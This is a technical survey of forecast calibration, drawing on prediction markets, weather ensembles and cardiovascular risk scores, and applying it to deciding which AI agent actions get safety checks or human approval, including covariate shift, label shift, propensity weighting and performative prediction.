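In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with 640 test cases, AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs. Neither policy approved a harmful action, according to the team's main safety measure. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, a simpler version of AMV-Guard reduced the cost of checks by 21%, with slightly lower task success.

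The calibration map doesn't use the action, so it has the same weakness as other pooled maps. If addresses for valuable shipments are out of date more often than others of the same age and source, the map will underestimate the risk for those shipments, where the losses are largest.

The simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also separates calibration from the choice of which actions to scrutinise. Recalibration reduced ECE by 94.5%, but ranking actions by failure probability alone left harm in 14.75% of runs, compared with 5.82% when the ranking used probability times consequence. Including consequence also raised the share of actions sent to human approval from 6.9% to 12.6%. The harm rates depend on the team's assumed constants for how well each safeguard works.

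## The record of forecasts in markets, weather and medicine

Experiments with agents often have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, too few to divide by kind of event and by horizon. Prediction markets, weather services and doctors produce enough forecasts for researchers to divide them into many such groups and compare each group with real outcomes. However, researchers don't control which forecasts people make in these settings or how people respond to them.

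### The calibration slope in prediction markets

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 64.7 million trades in 210,608 contracts on Kalshi, the exchange that supplied the questions for Prophet Arena. A price of 70 cents counts as a forecast of 70%. The study first appeared in February and covers trades up to the end of 2025. Le compared the results with about 220 million trades in sports, crypto and politics on Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on a blockchain.

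The study summarises calibration with a slope. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *m*(*p*) is the true frequency of the event among trades at price *p*, Le fits the line

$$\operatorname{logit} m(p) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit} p.$$

Here *b* is the **calibration slope** and *a* is the intercept. Perfect calibration requires *b* = 1 and *a* = 0. When *a* is 0, the true odds equal the odds implied by the price raised to the power *b*. For example, a price of 67 cents implies odds of 2 to 1, so at a slope of 2 the true odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Prices are too close to 50% when the slope is above 1 and too extreme when it is below 1. The fitted line has the same form as Platt scaling, so it is also a calibration map.

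Le divided the Kalshi trades into 216 cells by six domains, nine horizons and four trade sizes. The average slope across cells rose with the horizon, from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. At a slope of 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The next table gives the slopes for four of the domains at six of the horizons.

| Domain | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 1–2 days | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
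|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon. Sports prices were roughly right up to a week ahead but much too close to 50% beyond a month. Crypto prices had a calibration slope fairly close to 1 up to a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the final hours.

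A political contract that trades at 70 cents a week before it resolves has a slope of 1.83, which turns the price into a probability of about 83%. For a sports contract at the same price and horizon, the slope gives 71%. A map that knew the horizon but not the domain would have to give both the same probability. With the average slope of the six domains at that horizon, 1.22, this would be 74%, too high for one and much too low for the other. (All these figures set the intercept to zero. Le warns that a real correction must include it.)

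Politics also had the best Brier score of the six domains, 0.119, despite having the worst ECE, 11.7 points, because political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones so well. Sports and crypto had ECEs below 1 point but Brier scores of 0.185 and 0.174. These results are little evidence about very rare events, because Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

### How far to trust 216 slopes

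Le required at least 200 trades in each cell, and all 216 cells met that minimum, the smallest with 472. But trades in the same contract share an outcome, as do an agent's repeated forecasts within one run. When Le grouped the trades by event, the standard errors of the slopes were about 50 times as large as they would be if the trades were independent. An independent sample with about 1/2,500 as many trades would be equally imprecise, so the number of trades in a cell is a poor guide to its reliability.

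Le then estimated how much of the variation between the 216 slopes remains after allowing for this noise.

| Source of variation between slopes | Slopes treated as exact | After allowing for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Domain | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Combination of domain and horizon | 26.0% | 11.1% |
| Trade size | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Noise or unexplained | 12.7% | 54.4% |

More than half of the variation was noise. The part that depends on the combination of domain and horizon dropped the most, by about 15 points. That part is the main reason to fit a separate map for every combination, so the case for separate maps is weaker than it appears from the raw slopes. Politics remained the clear outlier among the domains.

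Horizon comparisons also mix different contracts, because an hourly crypto contract has no price a month before it closes. To check this, Le followed 2,859 contracts that traded in all of four broader horizon bands. The slopes for political contracts in this group were 1.34 within a day, 1.24 from a day to a week, 1.34 up to a month and 1.63 beyond that. Political prices were still too close to 50%, but a slope of 1.24 corrects a 70-cent price to only 74%, rather than 83%. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on which contracts are used to estimate the slope. Too few long-lived crypto and weather contracts remained to show a stable pattern.

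The slope for a whole domain can hide differences within it. The political slope fell to 0.93 between one and three hours before the close, but this average combined groups with very different slopes and does not show that traders had generally become overconfident. Trades about the Trump administration, 63% of these political trades, had a slope of 1.08, and Electoral College contracts had a slope of 1.81. A small group about the outgoing Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that contracts with higher prices won less often.

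Polymarket data support the main result for politics, with an average slope of 1.45 for political contracts and 1.06 for both sports and crypto. These averages exclude the two shortest of the nine horizons, where errors of about three hours in Polymarket's recorded trade times make the slopes unreliable. However, the two exchanges' slopes differ at some horizons. Beyond a month, the political slope was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket, so a 70-cent political contract corresponds to a probability of 81% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket.

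A Princeton senior thesis, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), examined 188,509 Polymarket markets and found an overall calibration slope of 1.11. Prices were further from the true frequencies at longer horizons, but the results for two of the horizon bands were no longer statistically significant after resampling whole events instead of single markets.

### Horizons counted back from the end

Sports prices looked nearly calibrated over Le's shortest horizon, which covers a whole hour, with a slope of 1.10. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, divided that hour into shorter periods, using 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey from March to May 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the close, prices were close to the frequencies with which contracts paid out. In the last ten minutes, the slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball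 and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey contracts that traded at 10 to 40 cents in those minutes almost never paid out.

Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay for insurance on the other side. A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that Moshrefi counts time back from the market's close, which coincides with the end of the game, and when a game ends can depend on who scores. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with a few minutes left, and its contract trades at 20 cents. If the team equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the trade may then fall more than ten minutes before the close. If it doesn't, the trade stays in the last ten minutes and loses. Losing trades are therefore overrepresented in the last ten minutes, even if 20% was the correct probability at the time.

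This breaks the rule that a stratum must exist before the outcome is known. An auditor could follow the rule by using the time left on the game clock, which traders can see. Le also measures horizons back from the close, so contracts that close early because the event has happened could cause a similar distortion.

### Temperature markets close to the peak

Weather markets show that forecasts can become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied 2,189 daily markets on the maximum temperature in ten cities. Each market divides the possible temperatures into ranges, usually 7 to 11 of them, and sells a contract on each.

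Brier scores improved steadily between 48 hours and one hour before the day's peak temperature. But contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents became overpriced as the peak approached. Six hours before it, their prices exceeded their win rate by about 10 percentage points. The largest error for cheap contracts was only about 0.9 points, at 48 hours. This pattern is consistent with Le's slopes for weather on Kalshi, which were lowest in the final hours.

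Qiu and Qiu then fitted a flexible calibration curve to trades from December to May and tested it on July. The average log loss fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, which could be chance. The curve's only input was the price, and most contracts were already close to calibrated, so correcting the few expensive ones could barely change the average. The error appeared again in a narrower test on July, with the price range and hours fixed in advance. Betting against every contract in the expensive group returned 51% after fees, although the 95% interval ran from 2% to 103% and the calculation ignores some trading costs.

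### Weather forecasts by lead time and severity

Weather services usually produce probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. If 30 of 50 runs produce a storm, the forecast is 60%. When the runs are too alike, the probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

In thunderstorm forecasts, overconfidence got worse with lead time, the meteorological name for the forecast horizon. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) compares an AI ensemble called StormScope with WoFS, an existing ensemble system, in each of the next three hours and at two levels of storm intensity. Both had too little spread at the longer lead times. Another AI model, NowcastNet, was severely overconfident at every lead time and intensity tested.

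Tropical cyclones showed the opposite pattern. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) ranks the reference wind speed at each location among the ensemble's predictions. In a calibrated ensemble, every rank is equally common. For storms in 2025, the lowest and highest ranks were too common in the AI ensembles at short and intermediate lead times, and the ranks were closer to even at long ones. At intermediate lead times, the highest ranks were especially common, which suggests that the ensembles predicted winds that were too weak. Underpredicting wind is more dangerous than overpredicting it, and a count of how often winds fell outside the ensemble would not distinguish the two.

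Forecasts of severe weather three to six days ahead showed a milder form of the cyclone pattern. In *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025), the models' probabilities were slightly too high on day 3, mainly where severe weather was most common, and this error shrank at longer lead times. The models also gave high probabilities less often as the lead time grew, which can keep forecasts calibrated even as they become less informative.

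*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) separates calibration from informativeness in forecasts of record-breaking weather. The models it compares predict single values rather than probabilities, so calibration here concerns the predicted values. As lead time grew, the forecasts became less informative and, in general, less well calibrated. Calibration worsened most sharply for HRES, the physics-based model in the comparison, and was usually best for Aurora, an AI model. But forecasts from most of the models, including HRES, were about equally informative. HRES therefore did relatively badly on a score that penalised its miscalibration and better on one that corrected the forecasts before scoring them. How a user ranks the models might depend on whether they can recalibrate the forecasts.

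Weather services recalibrate their forecasts. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applied a standard statistical correction to a physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble, and both became more accurate at every lead time. Correcting each ensemble before combining them also improved the combined forecast, but a combination of calibrated forecasts can still be miscalibrated. For example, if an event has a base rate of 50% and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give it an 80% chance, it happens 94% of the time, but the average of their forecasts is 80%.

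### From reliable to dangerous seasonal forecasts

A seasonal forecast gives the probability that, for example, next summer will be unusually dry. In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) graded such forecasts on a scale of 1 to 5, in response to a question in a UK government report. They tested System 4, the model then in use at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, by running it as if in real time for each year from 1981 to 2010. The forecasts were for two to four months ahead in 21 land regions, and gave the probability that a season would fall in the coldest, warmest, driest or wettest third of the record.

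Weisheimer and Palmer drew a straight line through each reliability diagram and graded its slope. They used frequencies and probabilities rather than logits, but the ideal slope is again 1.

| Grade | Condition on the slope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, perfect | Range includes 1, and all of it beats a constant base-rate forecast | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4, still very useful | Whole range at or above 0.5, but excludes 1 | Wet summers in East Africa |
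| 3, marginally useful | Clearly positive, but misses grades 4 and 5 | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2, not useful | Cannot be told apart from 0 | Dry summers in southern Europe |
| 1, dangerously useless | Negative | Dry summers in northern Europe |

A negative slope means dry summers were less common when the model gave them a higher probability. Farmers who chose a drought-resistant crop on such a forecast would have done better to ignore it. Temperature forecasts never received the lowest grade, and most received 3 or better. Rainfall forecasts did worse, and their most common grade was 3.

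The names of the individual grades make them sound more certain than they are. The range in the table is a 75% interval. There are 168 grades, covering 21 regions, two seasons, two events per season and two variables. If every true slope were 1, about 42 of the 168 intervals would exclude 1 by chance. Picking out the worst grade afterwards also tends to exaggerate the error, so forecasts for later years would be a fairer test of how well dry summers in northern Europe are predicted.

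Weisheimer and Palmer warn that a calibration map fitted to only thirty years of data may not produce reliable probabilities in new years. They recommend improving the model itself, for example with finer detail and a better representation of its uncertainty.

### Cardiovascular risk and the decision to treat

Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat for a disease that may not appear for ten years. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, argue that researchers check how well these scores rank patients far more often than whether the predicted risks are right. They cite a test of two cardiovascular scores on 2 million patients in the UK. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so the two ranked patients about equally well. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors started treatment at a ten-year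 risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

Medical studies often report calibration as an observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the number predicted. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks were too high on average.

A Portuguese study, *A 10- and 15-year performance analysis of ESC/EAS and ACC/AHA cardiovascular risk*, checked the risk score SCORE by horizon and sex in people aged 40 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease. SCORE predicted 21.4 deaths within ten years, but seven occurred, a ratio of 0.33. The exact 95% interval for the ratio is 0.13 to 0.67, so chance is an unlikely explanation. SCORE's ten-year predictions were too high overall and for men even when compared with deaths over 15 years. This confirms how large the overestimate was, but it does not test a 15-year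 forecast.

SCORE's risks were too low for women, particularly those with a predicted risk of 5% to 10%. Dividing everyone's risk by three would match the ten-year total but make the forecasts for these women worse, so some who needed treatment might not get it. The evidence for women is thin, though, because the whole cohort had only seven deaths in the first ten years. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. To expect 200 events in a stratum with a ten-year risk of 5%, a study would need to follow 4,000 people in that stratum for a decade.

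Many studies of ten-year predictions do not follow people for ten years. A 2019 meta-analysis, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, collected 74 tests of such predictions, and in 24 of them nobody had been followed for the full period. For 20 of these, the reviewers could extrapolate the ratio of observed to predicted events to ten years, which requires an assumption about how risk grows with time. Predicted risks were too high in most tests, but the pooled cohort equations underestimated risk in Chinese and Korean populations.

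Recalibration can improve predictions for every group in one cohort and still leave errors for some groups in another. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested a version of the pooled cohort equations in two cohorts in Singapore. In the first, recalibration improved the predictions for both sexes and all the ethnic groups. In the second, the recalibrated score did better than the original, but its predicted risks were still wrong for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

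A difference in base rates does not reliably show whether a score will be too high or too low in a new place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, the model's predicted risks were too high, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, a difference that would tend to make the predictions too low. The predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. The patients evidently differed in ways that the base rate did not capture.

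Calibration can also change over time in one place. European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos and freeze more for later use, which can make older predictions of success wrong. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes how the teams behind established heart surgery scores have updated them in response to such drift. A ten-year score is hard to keep up to date because the patients with complete outcomes began their follow-up at least ten years ago.

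Even when every outcome is recorded, treatment can make an accurate risk score look too high. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 people a 20% risk of an event if they remain untreated, and their doctors respond by prescribing a drug that prevents a quarter of the events. Then 150 events occur instead of 200, and the ratio of observed to predicted events is 0.75 instead of 1.

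## Evidence needed to reuse a calibration map

A calibration map fitted to the record of those 1,000 patients would lower every forecast of 20% to 15%. The lower figure is right for future patients whose doctors prescribe the same drug, but 5 percentage points too low at a clinic that doesn't prescribe it. Operators risk the same kind of error when a stratum has too few outcomes to fit its own map and they use a map fitted to another action, consequence class or horizon.

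### The transfer condition

A map that is correct on the stratum where it was fitted, the source, also gives calibrated probabilities in a target stratum if

$$P(Y=1 \mid s,\ \text{target}) = P(Y=1 \mid s,\ \text{source})$$

for every score *s* that occurs in the target. Where the two frequencies differ by 6 points, the borrowed probability is 6 points wrong. (If a map gives several scores the same probability, only their average frequency has to match.)

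The two strata can meet the condition and still have different base rates. If most payments get high scores and most file reads get low ones, harm will be more common after payments even if each score corresponds to the same probability of harm for both. Equal base rates don't show that the condition holds, because differences in harm rates at some scores can cancel differences at others.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) calls a classifier invariant across several domains, such as hospitals, if the outcome is equally frequent in all of them among cases given the same forecast. The paper proves that one map can then calibrate the classifier in every domain without raising its mean squared error in any. In its example of a classifier that is not invariant, patients with a forecast of 90% are ill 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% of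 the time at another, so any single map must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points at one of them. Wald and colleagues treat such a gap as a sign that the model may rely on clues whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Without outcomes from the target stratum, an operator can sometimes still correct a map by making an assumption about what differs between the strata. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes two common assumptions. Under **covariate shift**, the mix of cases changes, but the probability of the event for a case with given features stays the same. Under **label shift**, the event becomes more or less common, but the distribution of features stays the same both among cases where it happens and among cases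 where it doesn't.

| Assumption | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*X*) | *P*(*Y* given *X*) |
| Label shift | *P*(*Y*) | *P*(*X* given *Y*) |

Covariate shift can make a calibration map inaccurate even when the risk of each kind of case is unchanged. Suppose that half of the source payments with a score of 20% go to known recipients and have a 10% chance of harm, while the other half go to new recipients and have a 30% chance. In the target stratum, 90% of payments with this score go to new recipients, so the frequency of harm is 28%. The operator can correct the map by giving source payments to known recipients a weight of 0.2 and those to new recipients a weight of 1.8, which reproduces the target's mix. This requires the features of the target cases but not their outcomes. If the model had given the two kinds of payment separate scores, the old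 map would have needed no correction.

Label shift is plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. During a pandemic, more people with a cough have the disease, although the disease produces the same cough as before. If *p* is a calibrated probability in the source stratum, the correct probability in the target is

$$p' = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)},$$

where $w_1$ is the target base rate divided by the source base rate, and $w_0$ is the same ratio for non-events. If the base rate goes from 10% to 30%, then $w_1$ = 0.30/0.10 = 3 and $w_0$ = 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. A calibrated 20% becomes

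$$\frac{3 \times 0.2}{3 \times 0.2 + 0.78 \times 0.8} = 0.49.$$

The same calculation turns 5% into 17% and 80% into 94%.

The operator can estimate the target base rate from scores alone. Suppose 60% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones in the source stratum score above some cutoff. If 25% of target actions score above it, the target base rate *q* must satisfy 0.60*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.25, so *q* is 30%. This estimate is correct only if label shift holds.

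Podkopaev and Ramdas prove an upper bound on the error of the corrected probabilities. This bound grows with the error of the source map, the error in the estimated weights and the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If the weights above are exactly right, an error of 1 point in the source could become at most 7.7 points in the target. The effect is usually smaller. For example, at a source probability of 20%, an error of 1 point becomes about 1.6 points. In a simulation where the share of one class rose from 50% to 80%, the uncorrected probabilities were clearly miscalibrated, and correction with either true or estimated weights made them nearly perfectly calibrated.

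They also adapted conformal prediction to label shift. Their method weights each past case by how common its label is in the target data relative to the past data. If the weights are known, the prediction sets contain the true label at least as often as intended, but if the weights are estimated, this is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples. In a test on wine ratings, where one class's share rose from 10% to 40% and another's fell from 50% to 10%, sets built with estimated weights fell slightly short of the intended coverage.

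A simpler version sets a separate threshold for each label and needs no weights. Its guarantee holds under any change in base rates, but it splits the data between labels and tends to produce larger sets. For a yes-or-no event, a set containing both "harm" and "no harm" gives the operator no information, so Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that calibrated probabilities can be more useful in that case.

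### Why label shift rarely holds across horizons

The label-shift formula can adjust for harm being more common within 30 days than within one day, but it assumes that scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones equally well at both horizons. This is usually false, because a forecaster has weaker evidence about the more distant future, which makes the scores of the two groups overlap more.

Suppose harm follows 10% of actions within a day and 30% within 30 days. The raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmful and harmless actions. The mean score for harmless actions is 0 at both horizons, while the mean for harmful actions is 2 at one day and 1 at 30 days. The table compares the label-shift correction with the true frequencies for actions with the same raw score at both horizons.

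| Calibrated probability at one day | Label-shift correction for 30 days | True frequency at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 49% | 51% |
| 80% | 94% | 81% |

The correction is almost right at 20%, but it is much too low for the actions that seemed safest and too high for the ones that seemed most dangerous. An auditor who checked only around 20% would approve it.

Label shift adds the same constant to the logit of every probability, so it cannot change the calibration slope. Le found that market slopes vary with the horizon, which is evidence against label shift. The label-shift correction can also make good forecasts worse. If a forecaster is already calibrated at both horizons, the transfer condition holds whatever the base rates are, and applying the correction would turn a correct 20% into 49%.

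### From one day to 30 days

The covariate shift assumption doesn't hold across horizons either, because the event being predicted changes. If an agent's update corrupts a database on the twentieth day, the same case counts as harmless at a one-day horizon and harmful at a 30-day horizon.

Consider two groups of systems for which a forecaster gives a 2% chance of failure in the next day. In the first group, every system has a 2% risk each day, independently of what happened before. The share that fails within 30 days is

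$$1 - 0.98^{30} = 45\%.$$

In the second group, half the systems never fail and the other half have a daily risk of 4%. The share is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0.96^{30}) = 35\%.$$

The 2% forecast is calibrated at one day in both groups, so one-day data alone can't show whether the right 30-day probability is 45% or 35%. The 30-day probability would be only 2% if 2% of the systems failed on the first day and the rest never did, and it could approach 100% if the daily risk rose as a fault spread from one part of a system to the next.

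An auditor could tell the groups apart by following the same systems for longer. In the mixed group, the riskier systems fail first, so the daily failure rate among the survivors falls from 2% to 0.9% by the thirtieth day. But on the second day the rate is still 1.96%, and measuring the difference from 2% would take about 450,000 systems. By the time the difference is easy to see, the auditor already has nearly 30 days of records.

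An operator who extrapolates without such a record has to make assumptions about how much risk varies between cases and how it changes over time. Better features can help if they let a forecaster distinguish the two halves of the mixed group. The forecaster would then give daily risks of 0% and 4%, and 30-day probabilities of 0% and 71%. Those 30-day probabilities still assume that each system's daily risk stays constant.

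### Actions taken and actions not taken

A record of deletions shows how often harm followed when the agent chose to delete something. It doesn't directly show how often harm would follow if the agent deleted something in every case. Write *A* for the action taken and $Y_a$ for the outcome that would follow action *a*. The two frequencies are

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p,\, A = a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y_a = 1 \mid p).$$

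If an agent chooses an action in safer or more dangerous cases than average, the harm rate among the actions it takes differs from the rate it would cause by acting in every case. Suppose an agent considers deleting files in 1,000 cases with the same forecast, and half of the files have a backup. Harm follows 2% of deletions with a backup and 40% of those without one. The agent usually notices whether a file has a backup, and deletes 90% of the files with backups and 10% of the others.

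| | Cases | Deletions | Harms | Weight of each deletion | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 500 | 450 | 9 | 1/0.9 | 10 |
| No backup | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1/0.1 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 29 | | 210 |

Harm followed 29 of the 500 deletions, or 5.8%. If the agent had deleted the files in all 1,000 cases, the expected number of harms would have been 210, or 21%. A map based on the 5.8% is right as long as the agent keeps choosing its deletions the same way, but it fails if a new instruction makes the agent delete everything in a folder.

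The last two columns use **propensity weighting**, which weights each deletion by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the agent takes the action in that kind of case. The 50 risky deletions then represent all 500 cases without a backup. The weighting reduces precision, and the formula for the effective number of units shows that the 500 weighted deletions give about as much precision as 180 equally weighted ones.

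**Overlap** means that the action had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. If the agent never deleted files that had no backup, the data would include no outcomes of doing so. If half of 1,000 cases had no backup and deletions in the other half caused 10 harms, the harm rate for deleting everything could be anywhere from 1% to 51%, because the unobserved half could add between 0 and 500 harms. Collecting data on more deletions of backed-up files would not narrow this range.

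*Statistical Methods to Adjust for Treatment Switching in Real‐World Clinical Studies*, a review of clinical methods, lists five assumptions of propensity methods. One is overlap, which it calls positivity. Another is that the data include everything that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. If a user sometimes tells the agent that a file is only a copy, and the log omits this, the agent's deletions will be safer than the log suggests, even after weighting.

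The propensities must also be accurate. *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) argues that calibration is a necessary condition for a propensity model, because an overconfident model produces wrong weights. If a model put the propensity for files without a backup at 2% instead of 10%, the weighted total would be 1,010 harms in 1,000 cases, which is impossible. Analysts often discard cases with very low propensities to avoid extreme weights, but this can add bias. In the example, discarding every case with a propensity below 15% would remove all the deletions without a backup and give an estimated harm rate of 2%.

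A randomised trial avoids these problems. If chance decides whether the agent deletes a file or archives it, the operator knows the propensities and no unrecorded fact can influence the choice. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives an algorithm that learns from decisions assigned uniformly at random. It assumes that each case *x* and decision *a* have a true outcome probability *p*\*(*x*, *a*), which can depend on the case and decision in any way. The algorithm learns a single function of the case and decision. For every loss in a given set, decisions based on this function do nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen class. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of losses.

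Their basic result assumes that the decisions don't change which cases arrive later, so it would not cover users who learn how an agent approves payments and then rephrase their requests. Randomisation is also limited when the consequences are grave, because nobody should delete production data at random to calibrate a forecast. Operators can randomise between reversible actions, or use copies of the data, but applying the results to real irreversible actions is another case of transfer.

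### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Forecasts can influence outcomes even when the forecaster takes no action. For such cases, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a condition called performative stability. It implies that forecasts are calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on them, rather than against past outcomes.

Suppose people review actions more carefully when the forecast probability of harm is higher, so that a forecast of *p* results in a harm rate of 0.30 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 30% would be correct if nobody acted on it, but with review, harm occurs in 15% of cases. If the operator recalibrates the forecast to 15%, reviewers take less care and the rate rises to 22.5%. Further rounds of recalibration give rates of 18.75%, then 20.6%, and eventually settle at 20%, the only forecast that equals the resulting rate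 of harm.

Recalibration may also fail to settle. If the fraction is 0.44 − 1.2*p*, the stable forecast is still 20%, but starting from 30%, repeated recalibration gives rates of 8%, 34% and 3%, each further from 20% than the last. Perdomo and colleagues derive conditions under which retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for any online algorithm whose total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In this example, an operator who forecast the average of all past outcomes, instead of only the latest batch, would make ever smaller corrections and approach 20%.

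The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the problem as a distribution shift that occurs in response to deployment. This shift may be neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, because acting on a forecast can change the probability of harm for a case even when its features stay the same.

Agreement between forecasts and later outcomes does not show that the decisions were good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence outcomes and whose forecasts are computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes. It also discusses whether such forecasts have any value.

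*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

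Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 68% to 70% for slow tumours and from 30% to 50% for fast ones, and the two groups are equally large. A model trained on treated patients forecasts 70% and 50%. If the hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours, their survival falls to 30%, while survival for slow tumours stays at 70%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though a fifth of the patients with fast tumours die who would have survived with treatment. A calibration check would reveal the drop from 50% to 30%. But if the hospital responded only by recalibrating the forecast to 30%, the forecasts would be correct and patients with fast tumours would still go without radiotherapy.

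Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the distribution of outcomes. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions, but this holds only if the predicted outcome is the only one that matters. A hospital that stopped giving a treatment with no effect on survival would leave survival unchanged and still spare patients the side effects. The result also concerns models that give one probability per patient. A model that gave each patient one probability with radiotherapy and another without it could stay calibrated for both while the hospital changed whom it treats. Kim and Perdomo's function of case and decision has this form.

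### Results on new domains

Under some conditions, calibration carries over to settings without outcome data. Wald and colleagues studied linear classifiers with normally distributed features, some of which are unstable, meaning that their relation to the outcome differs between domains. They prove that if there are *d* unstable features, a classifier that is calibrated in more than 2*d* sufficiently varied domains uses none of them. It is then calibrated in every other domain of the same kind. With ten unstable features, this requires at least 21 domains.

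The theorem assumes unlimited data from each domain, no hidden variables and no direct effect of the domain on the outcome. Hospitals might satisfy the last assumption, since smoking causes cancer in the same way at all of them. Horizons and actions generally don't, because extending the horizon from one day to 30 directly raises the probability of harm, and different actions cause different harms. The theorem therefore supports reusing a map for a new customer more strongly than reusing it at a new horizon.

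Wald and colleagues also tested three ways to improve calibration across domains. The first fits an isotonic map to the pooled data. The second fits the isotonic map that minimises the squared error in the worst domain. The third penalises calibration error in each domain during training. The table shows average accuracy in unseen domains.

| Method | Satellite images, worst new region | Tumour images, new hospital |
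|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.6% | 66.7% |
| Pooled map | 33.1% | 71.2% |
| Worst-domain map | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Calibration penalty in training | 44.2% | 75.8% |

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how well calibrated the models were in the new domains. The tumour results also varied a lot over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points for ordinary training and 4.9 with the penalty.

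Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used a form of multicalibration to prepare for many covariate shifts at once. Let *w*(*X*) be the density of cases in the target divided by their density in the source. If the probability of the event for given features is the same in both, then for any forecast value *v*,

$$E_{\text{target}}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(Y-v)\bigr] = E_{\text{source}}\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X)=v\}\,(Y-v)\bigr].$$

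If the right side is small, the forecast passes a weighted calibration check on source data, and the equation implies that it is also calibrated in the target. A forecaster that passes the check for every weight in a collection is calibrated in every target whose weights belong to that collection. Kim and colleagues' main theorem uses a weaker check that does not test each forecast value separately, so it guarantees only that the average forecast in the target is close to the true base rate.

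One test used two US health surveys of about 20,000 adults each to predict death within 15 years. The death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, so using the source rate unchanged gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity weighting, based on the probability that a person comes from the source survey, reduced the error to 2.4 points, and the multicalibrated model reduced it to 0.5. A standard model without multicalibration was off by 1.1 points, so most of the improvement came from using people's features rather than from multicalibration.

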